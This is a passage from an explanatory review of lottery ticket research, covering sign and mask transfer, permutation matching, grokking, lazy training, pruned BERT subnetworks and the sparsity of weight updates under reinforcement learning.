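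They then changed the training method so that it no longer depended on trained normalization settings. At every step, it uses a random mixture of the current settings and their starting values, which favors signs that work with either. The researchers transferred these signs and the mask to a new random network with fresh normalization settings, and trained it on ImageNet in the usual way:

| Network | Weights left | Dense network | Learning rate rewinding | New sizes, signs from learning rate rewinding | New sizes, signs from the modified method |
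|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.26% | 75.11% | 73.20% | 74.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.26% | 74.58% | 71.94% | 73.65% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41% | 69.42% | 69.25% | 67.99% | 68.66% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.42% | 67.76% | 64.03% | 66.02% |
| MLP-Mixer | 21% | 59.57% | 59.18% | 57.54% | 59.17% |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.57% | 58.61% | 56.91% | 58.62% |

With the modified method, the new networks came within about a point of the dense network in all cases except the sparser ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. The ResNet-50 result with ordinary learning rate rewinding is still hard to reconcile with *Sign-In to the Lottery*, where final signs recovered full performance. The two studies took their signs from different pruning methods, which may explain the discrepancy.

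This is close to the original goal of training a sparse network from random values, but only the sizes of the weights are random. The mask and signs come from long training. For ResNet-50 with 14% of its weights left, the method needs about 65 epochs before the final training begins (20 to warm up and five in each of about nine pruning rounds). The same signed mask works for any random draw, so we can learn little from its success about what a particular random network contains.

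Gadhikar and colleagues tried to get the signs without dense training. Their method, Sign-In, starts from a fixed mask and writes each remaining weight as the product of two trainable numbers. It periodically rescales these numbers without changing their product, which helps the weight cross zero. In the one-neuron model, Sign-In corrects a sign that dense training can't, and combining it with dense training solves the task from every start. In real networks, Sign-In improved sparse training but remained less accurate than methods that begin with a dense network. They also proved that no such rewriting of the weights can fully replace the way dense training corrects signs.

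### Moving a mask to another random network

A mask from one network may fail in another because the corresponding neurons are in different places. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's output, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 16 neurons therefore has 16! (about 21 trillion) equivalent orderings.

In the four-weight network, the weights from x to neurons A and B were 0.5 and −1, and the weights from A and B to the output were 2 and 1. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) solved the task by keeping A. A second random network might have incoming weights of −0.8 and 0.6 and outgoing weights of 1 and 1.5. The same mask would keep A, but this A responds only to negative numbers, so training can only shrink its output to zero. The mask can still work if its entries for the two neurons are swapped, giving (0, 1, 0, 1), which keeps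 B. For positive x, B already outputs 0.6 × 1.5 × x = 0.9x, and training only has to raise 0.9 to 1.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this idea in real networks:

1. Train a dense network from one random start and find a mask for it by iterative pruning.
2. Train a second dense network from a different random start.
3. Pass training images through both networks. Going layer by layer, reorder the first network's neurons so that their outputs correlate as closely as possible with those of the second.
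4. Reorder the mask in the same way. If mₗ is the mask for layer l and πₗ is the reordering of that layer's neurons, the new mask is πₗ mₗ πₗ₋₁ᵀ.
5. Return the second network to its weights at epoch k, apply the reordered mask, and train.

The table shows their results with 90% of the weights removed and k = 25. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that matching recovered:

| Network and dataset | Ticket with its own weights | Other network, original mask | Other network, matched mask | Share recovered |
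|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.43% | 88.78% | 89.97% | 45% |
| ResNet-20 at 16 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 96.19% | 95.66% | 96.11% | 85% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.91% | 89.80% | 90.76% | 86% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.15% | 59.44% | 61.32% | 33% |
| ResNet-20 at 16 times the width, CIFAR-100 | 82.14% | 79.42% | 80.59% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.74% | 64.77% | 66.37% | 27% |

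Matching helped in every case, but on ImageNet it recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the matching was poor there. Finding the best reordering of a whole network is NP-hard, so they used an approximate method. For ImageNet, they also matched neurons on only a small part of the training data. After matching, the error barrier between the two dense networks was higher on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets. Wider networks are easier to match, and their matched masks came closer to the original tickets. These results support their explanation but don't rule out that a ticket needs something else from its own weights.

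Matching the mask also matters more with more early training (a larger k). At k = 0, matching added only 0.12 points for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but there was less to recover, since even the original ticket had fallen to 89.45%. In a ResNet-20 of four times the usual width with 3% of its weights left, increasing k from 0 to 100 lowered accuracy from 92.63% to 91.87% with the unmatched mask but raised it from 92.81% to 94.14% with the matched one. A likely reason is that neurons specialize during training, and an unmatched mask then removes connections they depend on.

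The procedure doesn't save any computation. On the CIFAR datasets, each dense network trained for 200 epochs, and finding the mask took about ten pruning rounds of 50 epochs each. Adnan and colleagues found that matching can work before the second network finishes training, which reduces the computation somewhat. But nobody has matched the neurons from the random weights alone, so the method doesn't show how to tell at initialization which neuron will perform which function.

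### The region that the mask leads back to

The work on matching assumes that a mask belongs to a particular region of good solutions. A network's weights together define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask holds some coordinates at zero, which confines training to a flat slice of the space. In a network with three weights, for example, removing one leaves a plane. Paul and colleagues proposed that a round of IMP succeeds if and only if the slice defined by its new mask passes through the low-error region around the previous round's solution.

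Experiments compared the solutions from successive pruning rounds. When the weights of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 were rewound to step 0 or step 250, the subnetworks were less accurate than the dense network, and there were error barriers between one round's solution and the next. With rewinding to step 2,000, the subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy and the barriers disappeared. The results were similar for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where rewinding to step 1,250 failed and rewinding to step 5,000 succeeded.

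At light pruning, setting the smallest weights to zero left the network inside the low-error region. Heavier pruning moved it outside, but retraining from the rewound weights produced a network inside the region again. At the sparsity where IMP failed, even the retrained network was outside the region. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that the slice no longer passed through the region, though SGD may instead have failed to find the part that remained.

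This picture also explains why IMP removes weights gradually. Zeroing many weights at once moves the network far, and if error rises steeply around the solution, the new slice may miss the low-error region. Retraining between rounds redistributes the sizes of the weights, producing new small ones that can be removed with little damage.

Paul and colleagues found that there could still be an error barrier between the dense solution and the sparsest good one, even when every pair of successive solutions was connected. Adnan and colleagues dispute how to interpret this. Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network whose neuron outputs vary too little, which raises the error even if the original two are compatible. When they rescaled the outputs to correct this, the barrier between the dense and sparse solutions stayed low. However, their correction changes the averaged networks,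 so the two papers don't measure quite the same thing.

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) compared tickets with the pruned networks that had supplied their masks. After training, a ticket ended in the same low-error region as the pruned network and computed a very similar function. With the same mask but new random weights, training ended in a different region, separated from the first by a barrier of higher error. The tickets' gradients gave them no advantage at initialization or early in training, so they weren't simply easier to train in general. Evci and colleagues concluded that a ticket relearns the solution its mask came from.

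Adnan and colleagues measured how similar the relearned solutions are. They retrained a ResNet-20 ticket five times with different data orders, and the resulting networks disagreed on 3.5% of CIFAR-10 predictions. The disagreement rate was 9.3% for five networks from separate IMP runs and 10.7% for five with matched masks and different random weights. Averaging predictions works better when the networks make different mistakes, so the ensemble with matched masks reached 91.75% accuracy, slightly more than the 91.43% for the ensemble of retrained tickets, although its members were individually less accurate.

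### Luck or fit

The evidence doesn't support the idea that a winning ticket depends on a rare, lucky draw of initial weights. Frankle and Carbin's MNIST results averaged over tickets from five random draws, so success didn't depend on an exceptional draw. In small networks, a constant can replace the size of every weight in a layer, and in large networks, the sizes can be redrawn at random if the signs come from training. In Adnan and colleagues' experiments, a mask from one network worked better in a second network once their neurons were matched, even though the second network wasn't chosen for any special quality.

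A winning ticket needs a fit between its mask, the signs of its initial weights and a region of good solutions. Bebchuk and Shavit likewise describe a ticket as a mask together with its initial values. In some networks, however, this fit hardly matters, as Kuhn and colleagues found with ResNet-18 and VGG11.

This favors selection more when the signs come from the random draw than when they come from training. In LeNet, the draw supplies the signs, and training finds a mask that suits them. The initial weights therefore influence which connections end up doing which job, although another draw would have worked equally well with a different mask. In ResNet-50, about half of the signs change, so training has to supply much of what makes the subnetwork work. The dense network is also unstable at step 0, so the draw doesn't determine which solution the mask will have to fit.

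## Whether ordinary training amplifies structure already present

Ordinary training uses no mask, so SGD may never use the good subnetworks that a random network contains. According to the discussion under *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, neurons that detect dogs when a supermask is applied don't respond to dogs while the rest of the network is attached, so nothing causes SGD to strengthen them as dog detectors.

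Training might select something less complete than a working subnetwork, such as neurons that weakly approximate a useful function at initialization. That would still partly support Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that SGD selects and trains a well-initialized part of the network.

### How a small head start can grow

Suppose two ReLU neurons both respond to positive x, and the task is to return positive numbers unchanged. Each neuron adds x times the product of its incoming and outgoing weights to the output. Both of neuron A's weights start at 0.2 and both of neuron B's at 0.1, so A contributes 0.04x and B contributes 0.01x.

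SGD changes a neuron's incoming weight in proportion to its outgoing weight, and vice versa, so larger weights grow faster. With very small steps, neuron A's weights stay exactly twice as large as neuron B's. Training stops when their contributions add up to x, with 0.8x from A and 0.2x from B. Training has multiplied both contributions by 20, and A, which started with larger weights, supplies most of the output. A neuron with both weights at exactly zero would have stayed there.

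*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey posted in 2023, describes a similar argument from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about induction circuits in transformers. These circuits have two parts, and each part lowers the loss only if the other is present, so it is hard to see how gradual improvement could produce either one. The random network may already contain a crude version of one part, such as a component that attends equally to all earlier words. That makes the other part slightly useful, and each improvement in one then increases the gradient for the other. This could also explain why some abilities appear suddenly.

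Both arguments show only that amplification is possible. Testing whether it happens requires a network whose features are visible both before and after training.

### Reading the features of a small network

Bebchuk and Shavit used such a network to evaluate a formula made of clauses with four variables each, such as (x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈). The formula is true if every variable in at least one clause is true. Most of their examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons and 8 or 16 clauses, some of which may share variables.

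A matrix C₀ first mixes the variables together, as the earlier layers of a deep network might, and the first-layer weights W₁ then connect these mixtures to the hidden neurons. Because of the mixing, W₁ shows no visible structure even after training. But apart from a constant, the hidden neurons receive W₁C₀x, so the product C₁ = W₁C₀ shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original variable. For every neuron and clause, C₁ contains four numbers, and Bebchuk and Shavit look for two patterns in them:

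- Four positive numbers, in a neuron that counts toward "yes". If all four are 1, the variables are 0 or 1, and the neuron subtracts 3 from the sum, it outputs 1 when the whole clause is true and 0 otherwise.
- One positive and three negative numbers, in a neuron that counts toward "no". This neuron responds most when one variable is true and the other three are false.

They call these patterns codes. The distance from a code is the number of entries that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. A near-code has at most one such entry. Near-codes are common by chance. If only signs count, five of the 16 possible sign patterns are within one entry of the all-positive code, and 11 are within one entry of some code with a single positive number.

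A neuron with four weights is enough to show how a near-code can become a code. Let the mixtures be x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄, with weights chosen for illustration:

| | Weights on the mixtures | Response to x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.2, 1.0, 0.4 |
| After masking | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 |
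| After training one weight | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |

The neuron starts with a near-code, because only its response to x₂ is negative. Either deleting the two smallest weights or raising the third weight by 0.3 turns the near-code into a code. Each change also alters the neuron's responses to all four variables, because every weight acts on a mixture of them.

Masking can therefore create codes that were absent from the dense network. In the run mentioned earlier, masking the starting weights gave 85.6% accuracy and retraining gave 96.3%. The trained dense network reached 97.8%, but applying the same mask to its trained weights gave only 72.5%. The masked starting network had many more codes than the unmasked one. Ordinary training starts from the unmasked network, so the 85.6% is weak evidence about what structure SGD can use there.

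### Which near-codes survive

A separate experiment compared the sites (a site is one neuron paired with one clause) that ended up with codes to all sites at the start. The networks had 32 hidden neurons, and the masks kept half of the first-layer weights. To choose the ticket mask, Bebchuk and Shavit trained the dense network and estimated how much it would suffer from losing each weight. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the chance that a near-code becomes a code, relative to the chance for a site that starts further away:

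| Network | Final accuracy | All sites that start near a code | Final code sites that start near one | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 77.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% | 2.3 |
| Random mask | 73.6% | 37.0% | 54.6% | 2.0 |
| Ticket mask, weights from initialization | 76.7% | 37.1% | 69.3% | 3.8 |
| Ticket mask, weights from epoch 10 | 76.9% | 39.4% | 78.9% | 5.8 |

The ticket mask places near-codes where codes later form more often than a random mask does, though it doesn't create more of them. Under the ticket mask, 69.3% of these places start near a code, compared with 54.6% under the random mask. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because the ticket mask comes from a network that had already formed its codes.

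The first row is the most direct evidence about ordinary training. Near-codes were more than twice as likely as other sites to become final codes, so dense SGD favors structure already present in the random weights. But about 40% of the final codes came from sites that started at least two entries away, which is a lot of construction for a network this small. The table also pools the two kinds of code, which have different chance levels, but this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Bebchuk and Shavit plotted the two kinds separately during sparse retraining, the sites that became codes had started closer to a code than the other sites in both cases.

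Some promising near-codes did not survive training, and this happened more often in neurons that had many of them. Interference is a likely reason. If a neuron responds with strength 1 to all eight variables of two clauses and subtracts 3, two true variables from each clause produce the same output as one complete clause. The network can correct such false alarms by combining neurons that carry different sets of clauses, but this becomes harder as each neuron carries more clauses. The link between crowding and loss is a correlation, but competition for space within neurons would explain it well.

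Crowding would also explain why codes move. In the run described above, one neuron had a code for a certain clause when the masked network started retraining. If that code had stayed, the neuron would have ended up with four all-positive codes. Instead, the code appeared on another neuron, leaving the first with three. Since the output adds up evidence from all the neurons, the network can detect the clause with the code on either neuron.

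Bebchuk and Shavit therefore count a code as recovered if it reappears on any neuron. Recovery by this measure was consistently higher than recovery on the same neuron, as expected, because it includes every same-neuron match. Comparison with random masks is more informative. The ticket trained from initialization recovered 53% of the dense network's codes on the same neurons, and the random mask recovered 20%.

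For these reasons, Bebchuk and Shavit deny that the initial weights contain a finished circuit. They describe the starting near-codes as a scaffold that training may sharpen, move or reject. They also describe "recruited" codes, which form quickly at sites that didn't look promising early on. They don't regard these as counterexamples, because the scaffold belongs to the network as a whole and isn't a fixed list of sites. This makes their account harder to refute, since they can count a near-code that fails as rejected and a distant site that succeeds as recruited. The claim that near-codes have a statistical advantage is still testable, and the experiment supports it.

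They also tried to use this advantage by choosing masks early in dense training, based on each site's distance from a code and its movement toward one. The resulting sparse networks recovered substantially more exact codes than networks whose masks were chosen by weight size at the same point, but they were only slightly more accurate. In larger networks, with 128 to 256 hidden neurons, every mask-selection rule they tested came close to full accuracy. At that size, it seems to matter little which of the available near-codes a mask preserves.

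Some of these masks outperformed others despite overlapping less with the mask from the fully trained network. The survey *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests that if supermask searches and pruning after training found almost identical subnetworks, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture about SGD. The mask results complicate this test, because a mismatch would prove little if different masks can preserve the same features.

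Bebchuk and Shavit are cautious about how far their results generalize. They recall that the cancer researcher Judah Folkman said of his early successes that he could probably cure mice. For an image classifier, nobody has the complete list of codes needed to measure distances at initialization.

### What happens during the delay in grokking

In grokking, a network first gets every training example right while doing badly on the test examples, and much later its test accuracy rises sharply. If training only had to find a good subnetwork, this delay might be the time it takes to find it.

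Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this idea mainly on addition modulo 67, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 67. They trained a small network on 40% of the 2,211 sums, pruned it by magnitude at various points, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained. Masks taken after the network had generalized, at about epoch 25,000, nearly eliminated the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. Masks from earlier epochs didn't lead to full generalization.

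Smaller or fewer weights alone didn't explain the benefit. Dense networks whose initial weights had the same overall size as the ticket's generalized more slowly than the ticket. Equally sparse networks with masks from SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow did worse than the dense network. The magnitude mask changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was rising most.

This timing counts against a simple selection view. If the winning subnetwork had been gaining strength since the start, an early mask should have picked up part of it, but the mask became useful only when the solution appeared. A defender could reply that weight size is a crude measure and that the right structure was growing before its weights stood out. In Bebchuk and Shavit's network, too, closeness to codes revealed the emerging structure before weight size did.

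In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorized its training data, froze the weights and searched for a mask with edge-popup. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, so the memorizing network contained a subnetwork that generalized. But its weights were no longer random, and the search used the training labels. Ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reached 100% by epoch 1,400. Combining the two was faster at first, reaching 82% at epoch 600, compared with 53% for weight decay alone and 68% for the mask search alone.

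After generalization, each neuron's weights on the 67 possible inputs rise and fall periodically, which lets the network solve this task by adding numbers the way one adds angles on a clock. The dense network's weights looked random at initialization and still did at step 2,000, but the ticket's were already periodic by then.

Random weights already contain faint waves. Any list of 67 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 33 frequencies. If the numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve, the strongest frequency accounts for about 12% of their variation on average, compared with 3% for a typical one. Training therefore has something to amplify, but comparing masks can't show whether it amplifies the frequency that was strongest at the start.

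*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tested the effect of the starting point more directly. It computed in advance the subspace, or restricted set of directions, that the network's solution would use, then started training closer to that subspace. With nothing else changed, the median step at which networks generalized fell from 64,050 to 150. The closer a network started, the shorter the delay before it generalized. In ordinary runs, the embeddings (lists of numbers representing each input) moved toward this subspace long before test accuracy rose. An ordinary random start is therefore far from the subspace this task requires, and the network spends much of the delay changing its representation.

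### When the outcome becomes predictable

If the head-start argument is right, measurements at initialization should help predict which parts of a network will matter. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) tested something similar in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite another network's internal signals as combinations of a few entries, or atoms, from a large dictionary. Researchers use them to look for interpretable features. Yang trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed.

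To measure whether an atom has a clear grammatical meaning, Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activate it most and found the share with the most common part of speech. This share is the atom's purity. Random selections have a purity of about 0.22. The table shows the rank correlation between an atom's purity at various steps and its purity at the end of training:

| Training step | Share of training | Correlation with final purity |
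|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

An atom's purity at the start of training did not predict its final purity, but its purity at step 1,000 was a useful predictor. The tenth of atoms with the highest purity at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. Across dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 atoms, the rank correlation between purity at step 1,000 and final purity ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. Even a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in rank.

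Yang calls this a weaker analogue of lottery tickets, because the winners emerge after training has begun and depend on the other atoms continuing to train with them. The initial weights may still have influenced the result. In Yang's theory, the atoms start out undifferentiated, but this state becomes unstable and small random differences push each atom in its own direction. Purity might be the wrong measure for detecting those differences. The language model had also finished training, so the experiment shows how atoms divide up existing features, not how a language model forms those features.

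Yang applied a related measure to grokking, comparing how spread out a network's internal signals are with how sharply a simple clustering model can separate them. Above a certain threshold, the signals can begin to split into groups. Networks learning addition modulo 97 crossed this threshold after about 37 steps but generalized only after about 8,900. With weight decay at a tenth of its usual strength, generalization took about 147,000 steps, and without weight decay, the networks didn't generalize within 50,000. Yang concludes that the networks become "eligible" to generalize almost immediately. But the networks without weight decay crossed the threshold just as early, so crossing it doesn't mean a network already contains the solution.

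Oversized networks also often leave some parts unused. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* finds that when a student network has more hidden units than its task needs, only some come to match the teacher's. This fits the lottery picture, but it would also occur if the units were interchangeable at the start and chance events during training determined which ones the network used.

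### Lazy training and a different kind of ticket

There is a kind of training in which the stock of features really is fixed at initialization. If the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here f(θ) is the output for a given input when the weights are θ. The gradient ∇f(θ₀) has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the output would change if that weight increased. Each entry is a function of the input, and the random initialization fixes that function. Training can only set how much of each function is added to the output. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to feature learning, in which the hidden neurons change what they respond to.

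The four-weight network illustrates this approximation. For positive x, neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the output is x. For small changes, the output rises by 0.5x per unit increase in the outgoing weight and by 2x per unit increase in the incoming weight. Reaching 3x requires another 2x. Under the approximation, the smallest change that adds this raises the outgoing weight by about 0.24 and the incoming weight by about 0.94. The real network would then output 2.24 × 1.44 × x ≈ 3.22x rather than 3x, because the approximation ignores the product of the two changes. In the lazy description, 3x was therefore available from the start, even though no mask could have produced it from these weights.

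Very wide networks can be lazy because their output sums the contributions of so many neurons. If each of 10,000 neurons changes its contribution by one ten-thousandth, the output can change by 1 while each neuron hardly changes.

John Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) used this idea to restate the hypothesis. He doubted that a random network contains a dog-recognizing circuit, and argued that pruning changes what the neurons compute.

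In Wentworth's alternative, the tickets are the functions that the straight-line approximation can produce. He calls this set the parameter tangent space, and the random initial weights determine it. SGD then discards the functions that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random. Such a ticket isn't a subnetwork, since it may involve small changes to every weight. Wentworth said he wasn't confident enough in the idea to bet against someone likely to understand the subject.

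This version keeps the idea of a repertoire and avoids the main objection to supermasks, because SGD can reach these functions without first deleting any weights. It also claims less about what is present at initialization. No neuron has to detect dogs at the start, as long as some combination of small weight changes would make the network's output detect them.

### What feature learning does to the restatement

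A reply posted the same month, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, objected that this approximation leaves out feature learning. (NTK stands for "neural tangent kernel", the standard mathematical description of lazy training.) In the infinite-width limit, training doesn't change the functions that hidden neurons compute. Any neuron that detects cars after training would therefore have to detect them at initialization, which is extremely unlikely. The limit also can't explain why training on one task usually helps a network learn another with few examples, since the network gains no new features to reuse.

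In the discussion that followed, Wentworth questioned whether the relevant features had to be single neurons, because combinations of neurons might still change. He also thought the approximation captured most of what mattered for performance on the original task. The reply's author answered that a typical combination wouldn't change noticeably either, and that the approximation had matched real networks mainly on simple problems and tended to fail on harder ones. In *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2022) acknowledged that linearized training had performed well in earlier experiments, but showed that the linearized description becomes trivial as networks get very deep.

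Width alone doesn't force a network to be lazy. Yang and Hu (2021), in *Tensor Programs IV*, confirmed that the standard ways of scaling a network have no infinite-width limit in which features are learned, but found simple changes to the scaling that let hidden features keep changing in an infinitely wide network. How much new structure training creates therefore depends partly on how the network is scaled.

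The small networks in this section learn features. In Bebchuk and Shavit's network, hidden neurons acquire codes they didn't have at initialization, and in networks trained on modular addition, random-looking weights turn into waves. In both cases the starting weights affect what training does, but they don't supply the finished features.

The stability experiments test whether the approximation holds in larger networks. If it held throughout training, the output would be a linear function of the weights, and the usual training losses would be convex. Averaging the weights of two solutions, in any proportion, could then never give a higher training loss than the worse of the two. But in the four deeper networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, some averages of two runs from the same random weights did no better than guessing. Those networks can't have stayed lazy from step 0, so SGD wasn't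 selecting from the functions available near their random weights.

Dense ResNet-20 passes this test from about step 2,000 onward. This is compatible with a version of Wentworth's idea in which the tickets are the functions available near the weights at that step. But by then the network has processed about 256,000 labeled images, so training has helped create the set of functions from which it later selects.

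## Starting weights that were themselves trained

By step 2,000, ResNet-20 has some learned structure for later training to select from. A language model has far more after its first stage of training. Developers first "pretrain" the model to predict hidden or upcoming words in a huge amount of text, then "fine-tune" it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task or behavior. If any stage of training is mostly selection, it is most likely fine-tuning, because the starting weights already contain a lot of information about language.

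### Matching subnetworks in BERT

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran IMP on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. In each round they fine-tuned the network on a task, removed the 10% of remaining weights that were closest to zero, and reset the rest to their pretrained values. Only a small output layer for the task started from random weights.

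They found matching subnetworks for all ten language tasks they tried, and for the word-prediction task used in pretraining. Depending on the task, they could remove 40% to 90% of the weights. These are the results for four tasks, each on its usual scale with a maximum of 100:

| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | IMP mask, pretrained weights | Random mask, pretrained weights | IMP mask, shuffled pretrained weights | IMP mask, random weights |
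|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable?) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 24.2 | 18.6 |

The other task with 90% removed, WNLI, tells us little, because full BERT scored 54.9 on it and all the controls scored above 53.

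The controls lose at least ten points in every row of the table. Frankle and Carbin's control replaced one random draw with another, but the control in the last column replaces BERT's pretrained weights with random ones, so the gap there measures the value of pretraining as well as the fit between mask and weights.

Unlike large image networks, BERT didn't need its weights rewound to an early training step. Chen and colleagues tried resetting the weights to their values from points between 5% and 50% of the way through fine-tuning, but it didn't notably help on any task. On RTE, a small dataset, it lowered accuracy from 66% to about 62%. Pretraining had apparently already made the changes that early training makes in image networks.

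To see whether masks transfer between tasks, Chen and colleagues used one task to choose which 70% of the weights to remove, then fine-tuned the remaining subnetwork on another. Only three of the eleven tasks produced masks that matched the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. The mask from the pretraining task did so on every other task. A mask that removed the smallest pretrained weights, chosen without further training, did so on four. Masks from tasks with more training data tended to transfer better. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) later tried to improve this transfer by training the mask itself.

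A parallel study of BERT by Prasanna and colleagues found less difference between good and bad masks. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, even the worst subnetworks in that study trained well, which suggests that most pretrained weights are useful. Prasanna and colleagues removed whole attention heads and layers, while Chen and colleagues removed individual weights, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

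### Adapting a model with only a mask

In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept the pretrained weights fixed and learned only which ones to delete, whereas fine-tuning a BERT subnetwork changes its weights. Their method resembles edge-popup, but it keeps every weight whose score is above a fixed threshold rather than a fixed percentage of the weights. They even left the new output layer's weights at their random values and learned a mask for them. Mallya and colleagues had earlier used masks to adapt image networks, but had trained the output layer in the usual way.

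| Task | Training examples | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 67,000 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| SWAG (choosing a plausible continuation) | 113,000 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
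| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |

On all eleven tasks in the study, masked BERT scored within a point of fine-tuned BERT. Masked RoBERTa, based on a later version of BERT, scored within two points of its fine-tuned counterpart except on RTE, where it scored nine points lower.

Supermasks on random weights work best with a large share of the weights removed, but Zhao and colleagues got good results when their masks started with 3% to 10% of the weights removed and bad results when they started with 95% removed. A mask on BERT makes limited cuts to a network that already processes language well, whereas a supermask has to extract a working network from one that does nothing useful.

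Masking and fine-tuning also lead to closely related solutions. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the weights of a masked model and a fine-tuned one in varying proportions, accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the two lie in the same region of good solutions. Different random seeds gave different masks with similar accuracy.

This is good evidence for selection, though the mask-learning view still applies. Zhao and colleagues applied masks to about 71 million of BERT's weights. A mask that removes 5% of them can hold up to 20 million bits, so the small share of weights removed doesn't show that the mask contains little information about the task.

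### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

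They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their final weights were the same. In one case, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. Runs with different random seeds also tended to change the same weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

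Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork and compare them to a lottery ticket. But the weights outside this set stay in the model at their pretrained values and still contribute to every answer. The experiment shows that training can leave these weights unchanged, but it does not show that the model can work without them.

Much of the apparent sparsity also comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.05, neighboring stored values are about 0.00024 apart. If each training step moves a weight by 0.000001, a typical amount for reinforcement learning, the stored value changes only after more than 120 steps in the same direction. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes accumulate.

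Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore call the sparsity a "surface artifact". It largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite a study that found it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored at higher precision. With a measure suited to bfloat16, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise found that the gradients are dense and that the learning rate most affects how many stored weights change. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), an update can change nearly all of the higher-precision weights and still leave about 99% of the stored weights the same.

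The visible changes fall in similar places across models, which rounding doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the pretrained weights without changing the model's function, so the pretrained weights influence where the changes occur.

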